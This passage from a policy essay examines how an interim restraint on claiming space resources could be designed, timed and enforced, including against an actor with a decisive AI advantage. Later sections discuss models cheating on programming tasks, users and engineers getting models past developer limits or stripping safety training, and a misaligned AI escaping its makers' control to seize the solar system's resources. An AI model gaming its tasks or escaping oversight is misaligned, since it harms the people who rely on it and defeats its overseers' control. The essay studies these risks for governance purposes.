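A limit on quantity would remove most of the need for a trigger. A cap of one millionth of the Sun's output could apply as soon as governments agreed on it, and it would affect nobody for years because nobody is close to using that much. A ban on launching self-replicating probes could start just as early. Sceptical governments would give up no more than they would under a restraint that began only when an intelligence explosion was announced, and nobody would have to make that announcement.

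### Laws that expire

MacAskill gives 20 years as an example term for laws that lapse unless people reauthorise them. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison that every law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. Jefferson took the number from mortality tables, which showed that half the adults alive when a law was passed would be dead by then. If medicine ended ageing, his method would give no expiry date.

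What happens when governments can't agree by the deadline matters more than the length of the term:

| Default at the deadline | Who gains from a deadlock | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| The restraint lapses | Anyone who wants to start exploiting | Early collapse |
| The restraint continues, as Antarctica's mining ban will after 2048 | Anyone who wants to wait for ever | Permanence |
| The restraint continues while governments negotiate a replacement | Anyone who likes the old terms | Talks that drag on |

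Requiring consensus makes the restraint much more likely to end too early or last too long. If 110 governments vote, and each independently has a 99% chance of saying yes, the chance that all of them say yes is only 33%. A restraint that needed a unanimous vote to renew would probably lapse at its first deadline, and one that needed a unanimous vote to lift would probably stay in force long after nearly everyone wanted it gone. Governments vote in blocs, which improves these odds somewhat, but one determined objector could still block the decision.

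### Intelsat's temporary start

Intelsat, the satellite network that MacAskill cites as a precedent, kept its temporary terms in force until permanent ones were ready. Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010) reports 15 signatories to the interim agreement of 20 August 1964. The agreement took effect the same day and stayed open for signature for another six months, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966).

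The US took part through COMSAT, a private company created under an act of Congress. COMSAT explained that the technology was developing too fast for anyone to foresee what long-term terms should cover. Bargaining mattered at least as much as this uncertainty. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans accepted poor terms in return for a promise to renegotiate once they were stronger. The US got control of the early decisions, above all the choice of satellite, and tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

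The US started with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. But 14 kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members, which meant winning some European votes. If members hadn't agreed after 60 days, some of these decisions needed only 8.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans couldn't block such a decision forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

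The founders also required Intelsat's governing committee to report by 1 January 1969 on permanent arrangements to replace the agreement, after which the US had to call a conference. *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967–1969* includes an American contribution on those arrangements from October 1967, so officials had started work more than a year before the deadline. Governments negotiated from February 1969 until May 1971, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. According to COMSAT, 54 nations approved them. The agreements limited the US to 40% of the votes and required COMSAT to hand over management by 1979.

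A restraint on space could copy the deadline fairly easily, but the bargain would be harder to copy because the Europeans lost little by waiting while the American lead shrank. If a leader has self-replicating industry, its lead may grow, and everyone else should expect worse terms at each renegotiation. Forethought raises a similar problem for AI, where a US that was pulling further ahead might be less willing to give up influence later. Temporary terms would attract latecomers to a space agreement only if the restraint stopped the leader from growing in the meantime.

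Intelsat's interim period also lasted eight and a half years, although its founders had planned to renegotiate after about five. An industry that doubled every year would grow about 360-fold in eight and a half years.

### Counting time in computation

MacAskill suggests a law could also expire after the world's computers have done a certain amount of work. If AI does most of the thinking, decades' worth of thought might happen in a year, so a 20-year term could be far too long.

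Suppose the law allows as much computation as today's computers would do in *L* years. If the world's computing power doubles every *D* years, the allowance lasts

T = D × log₂(1 + 0.69 L / D)

With *L* set at 20 years, this gives:

| Doubling time of computing power | Time until the law expires |
|---|---|
| No growth | 20 years |
| 2 years | 6 years |
| 1 year | 3.9 years |
| 6 months | 2.4 years |
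| 1 month | 7 months |

Tying the law's expiry to computation is attractive because the law would come up for renewal sooner when the world was changing faster. But most computation has nothing to do with deciding the future of space, and a company could hasten the expiry by running its chips on any task. The leader in AI would probably have the most chips and the most to gain from an early expiry. Somebody would also have to count the computation, which would need inspections like those Plan A proposes.

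It seems safer to hold a review once a set amount of computation has been used, and to have the restraint expire on a fixed date. A leader that used up that amount quickly would then bring forward only the review, not the expiry.

### Who could lift it

If lifting the restraint required unanimity, even a small country could demand a lot in return for its consent. A two-thirds majority avoids this, but if each state has one vote, two thirds of the UN's members could together have less than a tenth of the world's people. A rich actor might win over enough small states quite cheaply. Weighting votes by population or by use of space would prevent that, but would give most of the control to a few governments, as Intelsat's weighted voting did.

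A deliberative body, such as a few hundred citizens chosen by lot, would have fewer national interests to defend. But a few hundred people would probably be easier to persuade than most of the world's governments, and MacAskill warns that AI might make very powerful persuasion possible and give power to whoever used it first. Plan A relies on superintelligent AIs, in consultation with human governments, so it depends almost entirely on people having built those AIs correctly.

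A vote to lift the restraint may not be reversible once probes have left, whereas a vote to keep it can be reversed the next year. If there were a vote every year, and each had a 2% chance of lifting the restraint by mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in 50 years would be 64%. Requiring a second vote five years after the first would make a mistake much less likely, at least if whatever caused the first mistaken vote had passed by then.

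The date of the vote also matters. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* recommends explicitly temporary terms for the first project to build AGI, because the project might become a de facto world government. If those terms expired at the same time as the restraint on space, whoever controlled the project could bargain over both at once.

### A tenth at a time

Governments could release space resources in stages. Plan A's space supplement raises the option of distributing a tenth of the resources now, a tenth in a century, a tenth in a millennium, and so on. A critic of the plan's epilogue would instead allocate everything within 1,000 light years of Earth and leave each further 1,000-light-year shell to a later competition or civic process.

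These schemes release very different amounts at the start. A tenth of the reachable universe is about two billion galaxies. A sphere with a radius of 1,000 light years contains roughly ten million stars, about a ten-thousandth of those in the Milky Way. The critic's version therefore leaves far more for later generations to decide, and lets them fix mistakes between rounds.

If a new shell opened every thousand years, settlers could still move outwards at nearly the speed of light. Other galaxies are a problem, though, because a probe to Andromeda would have to leave about 2.5 million years before that galaxy's shell opened to arrive on time. Guards like the nightwatchman would also have to stop settlers at each boundary until the next shell opened.

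Plan A's version has a different problem if the gaps keep growing tenfold. The last tenth would be released after ten billion years, when only a fifth of the galaxies reachable today would still be in reach. Releasing the furthest galaxies first would allow many of them to be reached in time, but the critic's order is the opposite.

In both schemes, the winners of an early round could use what they got to dominate the next one, and the critic accepts that later rounds would need adjusting for this. The danger is greatest inside the solar system, where a tenth of the Sun's output would be about two trillion times the energy people use today. Governments could start by allowing use of a millionth of the Sun's output and vote on each tenfold increase, so they would vote six times before anyone could use all of it. If industry doubled every year, it would use up each increase in a little over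 three years.

### How long an agreement might last

Alexander expects a US–China agreement on AI to last decades at most. His clearest evidence is that the arms control treaties START and New START together lasted a few decades, with New START suspended in 2023 and expiring in 2026. He also expects better chips and algorithms to let people train dangerous AI on a university department's hardware, which anyone could hide. Delaying AI also delays its help against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers.

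The first two reasons also apply to space. A government that falls out with its rival may leave any treaty, and cheaper rockets and robots would enable more actors to break this one. But a rule about asteroids need not deprive anyone of AI's help.

If agreements of this kind last 30 years on average and face the same risk of collapse each year, each has about a 51% chance of lasting 20 years and a 4% chance of lasting a century. An agreement would need a yearly risk below 0.7% to have an even chance of lasting a century. The Antarctic Treaty has been in force since 1961 and the Outer Space Treaty since 1967, so some agreements last much longer than arms control agreements do, though nobody has yet had much to gain by leaving either treaty.

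A long reflection lasting centuries therefore looks implausible if it depends on ordinary diplomacy. Unless trustworthy AI systems can keep the peace instead, as Alexander hopes, supporters of restraint should probably plan for a few decades and not count on more.

A permanent restraint would also be a failure. Alexander warns that suppressing technology for too long can trap a civilisation in pessimism and zero-sum thinking that is very hard to escape. But keeping the restraint a century too long would mean losing only a few hundred of 20 billion galaxies, and people could still lift it, whereas nobody could recall probes launched after it collapsed early. This favours continuing the restraint by default, with a duty to negotiate. A government that feared the restraint would never end would have good reason to leave, so a believable way to end it could make it last longer.

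80,000 Hours doubts that delay alone is enough, because serious delays sometimes need more international agreement than is feasible. It recommends working out in advance how to allocate property and settle disputes. Negotiators could use the interim period to write a non-binding draft of these rules, so that governments would have an alternative to a race if the restraint collapsed early.

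## Whether the rules could bind an actor with a decisive AI advantage

Whether a restraint collapses early depends mostly on what other countries can do to an actor that breaks it. They can do a lot to an actor of roughly equal strength, less to one with a temporary lead, and almost nothing to one with a decisive strategic advantage. An actor that strong would keep to the restraint only if its own laws, machines or wishes held it back.

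### Rivals who can hit back

Suppose two states agree to leave the asteroid belt alone. The table gives one state's yearly gain, in made-up units:

| | The other state keeps the rule | The other state breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the rule | 3 | 0 |
| It breaks the rule | 5 | 1 |

In any single year, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains more by breaking the rule, whatever the other does, but if both break it, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both kept it.

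Repetition can rescue the agreement, because a state that breaks the rule this year can expect its rival to break it from next year on. Say the state values next year's gains at a fraction *δ* of this year's, and let *q* be the chance that its rival is able to answer. If the rival can't answer, the cheat keeps collecting 5 a year. Keeping the rule then pays when

δ × q ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2

| Chance that the rival can answer | How much the state must value next year, compared with this year |
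|---|---|
| 100% | At least 50% |
| 80% | At least 63% |
| 60% | At least 83% |
| 50% | 100% |
| Below 50% | No amount of patience is enough |

Rivals with nearly equal AI capabilities are close to the case in the top row of the table. Many governments track rocket launches, so a state would notice if its rival began shipping heavy cargo to the asteroid belt. It could then send its own machines or cut off trade.

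A rival doesn't have to respond to cheating immediately to deter it. A state that values each year at 90% of the one before would still keep the rule if its rival took six and a half years to respond. But an industry that doubled every year would grow almost a hundredfold in that time, and the rival might no longer be able to respond. In the textbook game, cheating doesn't change *q*, but with machines that copy themselves, it does.

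### A leader that others can still reach

SpaceX already dominates space launch. It launches nearly 80% of all payload and makes 94% of American launches, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026). A second Bennett School article (2026) puts SpaceX's share at around 75% for 2025 and compares it with that of the East India Company, which carried about 72% of the tonnage shipped between Europe and Asia in the 1820s.

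In Forethought's November 2026 podcast, Parrack and Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the US around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship, its very large reusable rocket, is flying. If everyone else doubled their combined capacity every year, they would need more than six years to reach the US's initial level.

Parrack and Davidson ask whether the US could use a decisive lead in AI to lock rivals out of space. One possible tool is Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence system with interceptors in orbit. An interceptor that can hit a climbing missile could probably hit a climbing cargo rocket too.

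Parrack and Davidson list jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites as ways rivals could fight back. Jamming and hacking are the easiest to deny, while a strike on an American launch site would be an act of war against a nuclear power. These methods work best near Earth. A laser on the ground can't do much to a factory in the asteroid belt, and once that factory makes all its own parts, destroying the launch site won't stop it. Rivals therefore keep their leverage as long as the leader's space industry depends on Earth. A rule that machines in space must always need some part they can't make themselves would extend that period.

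Nuclear weapons are a weaker state's best protection. Parrack and Davidson also discuss whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the US to build that capability but not use it, though rivals may not want to rely on that forecast for their survival.

Patell and Guest (2026) worry that a country might attack first if it expects an American AI to threaten its existence, perhaps even at the risk of nuclear war. *Demonstrating Restraint*, their paper, examines how the US could reassure such countries. The risk of attack gives the country leading in AI a reason to bind itself early, while an attack could still hurt it.

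A promise alone would not reassure others much, since the AI leader could break it once invulnerable. Making a large sacrifice up front doesn't help either, because an aggressive leader gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack, and so would make the same sacrifice to appear peaceful. Patell and Guest describe two other difficulties. The first is the power shift, in which a penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer. The second is the type shift, in which a government that means well today may change its mind or lose office before it has the power to misbehave.

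They find more promise in penalties that the leader faces only if it misbehaves. The US could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the US broke its word, the host could seize or destroy them. But the US might not agree to store enough chips there for their loss to matter, and a country with overwhelming power might take them back. However, the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw an attack begin, so the US would have to strike two targets at once.

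Patell and Guest think reassurance is much more feasible if rivals are unsure that a decisive advantage is possible, or expect to catch up. A promise would then have to last only until they caught up. Patell and Guest's proposals are about national survival. A rival would probably accept weaker guarantees about asteroids, at least until it realised that losing the asteroids could eventually threaten its survival too.

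### Laws and officials in the leading state

If an actor's advantage is truly decisive, *q* falls to zero, and sanctions, counter-launches and threats of war all fail. Patell and Guest note that the leader might outgrow the international system and stop caring what other states think.

A president with a decisive AI advantage would still have to deal with a legislature, courts, generals and engineers. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, wants any national project to build superintelligence to have checks and balances strong enough to resist a drift towards dictatorship, and would prefer that several countries be in charge of it.

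Existing American law would be a weak check. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more say over first strikes, but point out that an unsuccessful 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. A strike by AI weapons might meet neither condition. Taking the asteroid belt wouldn't be combat, so Congress would need to pass a separate law on space. That law could require approval from both Congress and a regulator before anyone released self-copying machines.

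Splitting control among many people makes a secret power grab harder. In the discussion under *On owning galaxies*, a post about whether property would survive superintelligence, one commenter says that the head of an AI company who wanted its models to serve him personally would have to replace the alignment team with competent stooges and spend months changing every important model without anyone alerting the government. Another commenter replies that the company as a whole might align the AI to its own interests, which would not require such a conspiracy.

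The same is true of a country. Divided control protects citizens from a dictator, but it protects foreigners much less if the legislature, the courts and the voters all want the asteroids. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary when doing so seemed to benefit the US.

These checks must be in place before AI can do the jobs of the people who might refuse an order. MacAskill warns in another Forethought piece that even democracies could become autocratic once human labour no longer matters economically or militarily.

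### AI that refuses illegal orders

If the leader's power comes from AI, people could try to build the restraint into the AI. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) recounts a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. They based this on the law governing human agents, such as employees, who must obey the law whatever their employer says.

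This alone would do little to protect space resources, because an AI could dismantle the whole asteroid belt while fully obeying American mining law.

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) extends the idea to agreements between states. The AI agents would follow a government's instructions unless these broke a designated treaty. Before acting, an agent would use some computing time to check whether its plan was legal. A government could then make commitments that outsiders might verify, and the outsiders would need less intrusive monitoring of how it used its AI. Maas and Olasunkanmi say this depends on solving several technical, legal and political problems.

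For space, the choice of treaty would matter greatly. An AI agent designed to follow the Outer Space Treaty would have to decide what "appropriation" means, which governments still dispute. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that negotiators could write special rules of interpretation or set up a tribunal. The leading government could also withdraw from the treaty with a year's notice, and its AI could then help it claim space resources. To prevent this, the designers would have to make the AI keep following the treaty after its government had withdrawn, and few governments would agree to that.

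Maas and Olasunkanmi also leave aside private companies' AI agents, and companies may well reach the asteroids first. Governments could cover those agents by making treaty-following AI a condition of every space licence.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) treats an agent's reflection on the treaty as a technical gap, because the proposal assumes that AI can do this reliably. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when humans do them but harmful at an AI's speed and scale. For instance, a mining rule written for companies that spend a decade on one asteroid could fail badly if machines can mine a thousand in a month.

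Rivals would also have to check that the AI was what the leader said it was. Patell and Guest explain that anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo much of its safety training. The leader might also have a second, secret AI. Even if the model was as described, it could help build a successor without the same limits, unless it refused to do so. But that refusal might also stop people from correcting a bad rule, and so could itself cause lock-in. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that binding commitments by AI systems can leave no way out of a crisis and make extortion easier.

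### Do today's models stay within limits?

Developers can't yet guarantee that a model will stay within the limits they set. In February 2026, Patell and Guest called reliable refusal an unsolved technical problem and cited many cases of users getting models to do things the developers didn't want. A leader's own engineers would find this easier than ordinary users, because they could also retrain the model.

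AI models also break rules without being asked to. A commenter on *On owning galaxies* notes that models cheat on programming tasks, and takes this as a sign that they haven't truly absorbed their makers' rules and won't follow them in new situations.

Another commenter thinks models mostly follow their written specifications, and cheat on these tasks because training rewarded cheating. If so, better training could fix much of the problem, though the commenter also mentions results in which such cheating led to wider misbehaviour. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) studies how framing, context and social signals affect compliance. This matters here because a leader could choose how to frame its orders.

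An AI would have to follow a restraint on space very reliably, because a single breach could release a self-replicating probe. If it kept within its limits in 99.9% of decisions, and errors were independent, the chance of no breach in 1,000 decisions would be only 37%.

### A jointly built enforcer

The US and China could instead jointly build an AI to enforce a bargain between them. This idea came up in a debate about Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), which argues that some deals are possible only while their outcome is uncertain. Just as a homeowner can insure against lightning only before it strikes, two powers can make such a deal only before either knows which of them will win.

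The paper also describes deals about other uncertainties. A less risk-averse party could insure a more risk-averse one against there being fewer resources than expected. People who disagree about morality could agree that each will get more influence if their view turns out to be right, as judged by a trusted AI. All of these deals need someone to enforce them after one side has become much stronger, and according to the paper, AI will probably do much of the enforcement.

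A commenter on Forethought and finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a summary of the paper, proposes a "consensus" superintelligence. The US and China would agree on some moral principles, or only on a process of moral reflection, and train the AI on both Western and Chinese texts. Each side would have some influence over the AI's decisions. Each believes its own values are correct, so each might expect an honest process to favour it, which would make the deal more attractive to both. The commenter also thinks one shared AI would waste less than two rival camps competing across the universe.

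Another commenter objects that if the two countries could cooperate this well, they should agree not to build superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. That order seems right, because a joint AI that its makers couldn't control would be worse than none. A third commenter would write down only general principles of exchange and trust wiser people to apply them fairly later. That fits interim restraint better than a fixed split of the galaxies, which would settle a question that restraint is supposed to leave open. The joint AI could have the much narrower task of stopping anyone from taking large shares of space until people had decided.

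The joint AI would have to be stronger than any AI either country built alone. Each country would therefore have to give up its separate projects, or open them to inspection, while it could still leave the talks. Alexander reports in *Introducing Plan A* that the plan's designers think China might accept a shared regime partly because it is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it. The US would be giving up its lead, so it has more reason to refuse.

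A joint AI could also fail because one side secretly trained it to be loyal to that side, or because both sides overlooked the same flaw. Nobody would be strong enough to correct it afterwards. Other countries would have no say unless the two builders gave them one, even though the AI would also govern their share of space.

### A leader's own reasons to hold back

A leader might keep to the rule because it wanted to. It could already have more than it knew how to use, and giving some away would cost it very little. Suppose it values a share *s* of the Sun's energy at √*s*, and cares about other people's use of energy *w* times as much as its own. It then gives away the share *x* that makes √(1 − x) + w√x as large as possible, which is

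x = w² / (1 + w²)

| How much it cares about others, compared with itself | Share it gives away | That share, compared with human energy use today |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 50% | 9.5 trillion times |
| Half as much | 20% | 3.8 trillion times |
| A tenth as much | 1% | 190 billion times |
| A hundredth as much | 0.01% | 1.9 billion times |
| Not at all | Nothing | Nothing |

So even a rather selfish leader might leave everyone else extremely rich. But the leader could take that wealth back, and would still have decided the future of space alone. A leader that wanted to dominate others, or to fill the universe with as much of one thing as possible, might give them nothing.

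Moral uncertainty gives a better reason for restraint specifically. A leader that wasn't sure what to do with the galaxies could spend a century thinking and consulting everyone else, and would lose only about a fifty-millionth of what it could reach. Because it would have no rival to race, an actor with a decisive advantage could wait more easily than anyone else, but it would have this reason to wait only if it had doubts.

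A treaty cannot require the leading actor to have doubts. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, which would have to be done before the lead became decisive. They also point out that no official has ever held this much power, so past behaviour may do little to predict how one would use it. Restraint that relied only on the leading actor's conscience would end if that actor changed its mind or someone less scrupulous took over.

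### Would superintelligence make the rules irrelevant?

Some people think these rules are irrelevant because superintelligence would override any rule made before it. *On owning galaxies* makes this argument about property, and mocks the idea that shares in OpenAI will one day buy moons and galaxies. Property rights, on this view, are entries in government databases that hold only while somebody powerful enforces them. For example, the Aztecs were rich but could not stop the Spanish from taking their gold.

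The post also argues that even a superintelligence that respected the letter of the law could trick people into signing everything away. Several AIs might recognise one another's property, but humans wouldn't be parties to their agreement. And an AI that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived.

One reply argues that the survival of property is one of several possible futures. Companies train AI to follow a specification that requires it to serve its users and obey the law, and the commenter thinks there may be little time to change this approach before superintelligence. If the approach worked, the AI would take over a world that already had laws and owners, run by people who mostly wanted to keep both. The author answers that companies wrote these specifications for chatbots, and that learning to follow one in familiar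 situations is very different from wanting to follow it when a takeover is possible.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi gives a different reason why the strong might respect property. If taking other people's property became normal, everyone would have to fear being next, so even an actor that could easily rob someone might not want to start. He would give AIs property so that they had something to lose. This argument depends on there being several actors who all expect to meet someone stronger one day, so it gives little reason to expect restraint from a single actor that is permanently ahead of everyone.

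The sceptics' argument counts more against dividing up space than against restraint. If paper claims to galaxies become worthless, their buyers lose money, but a rule against claiming galaxies would have cost nobody anything. The argument also weakens the case for rushing to claim space resources, provided the people tempted to do so believe it.

Restraint could also matter before anyone has a decisive advantage. It might prevent a company from entering the intelligence explosion with working mines and self-copying factories, and it would give designers of a treaty-following AI a text to work from. Whether the rule lasted would depend on whether people built it into the AI and the institutions that survived. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume the legal order will adapt to superintelligence by itself.

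### If the AI itself is the first mover

A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, would not be a party to any treaty or loyal to a constitution. It might escape its makers' control and take the solar system's resources for itself. If it wanted as much matter and energy as possible, no amount would be enough. Its behavior would depend on how it was misaligned, as a commenter on *On owning galaxies* notes, and not every such AI would want to copy itself everywhere.

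Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that today's law is leading humans and AIs into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would do best to permanently disempower or destroy the other, even though the fight would badly harm both. They propose giving AIs basic private rights, including the right to make contracts and hold property, so that both sides could gain more from trade than from war. Assadi argues in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) that AIs that relied on the property system would not want to wreck it by killing or robbing people.

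These arguments work best while humans can still offer something or do damage. Alexander says that under Plan A, people would prepare to trade with any AI that escaped instead of treating it purely as an enemy. Unclaimed space would be an obvious offer, but an interim restraint would forbid anyone to promise it. Negotiators could add an exception, though a clever AI might then threaten people to get the space.

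If a misaligned AI already had a decisive advantage, no rule about space would stop it. Such a rule could still help beforehand by limiting what the AI could take over when it escaped. A lunar factory that needed parts from Earth would be far less useful to it than one that could copy itself completely.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (Axios; Reuters). The two sides planned another exchange by November. Nothing they announced appears to deal with space resources.

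The US has chosen voluntary rules at home. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on superintelligence that calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. It would do little to stop a government and its leading companies from doing something they both wanted.

Space could still enter the talks indirectly. Parrack and Davidson discuss how the American lead in launches might shape a bargain between the US and China even if no space race happens. The US could offer access to orbit in exchange for Chinese concessions on AI. The US would give up little today by promising not to take the asteroids, but China would have to judge whether the US would keep that promise once it had superintelligence.
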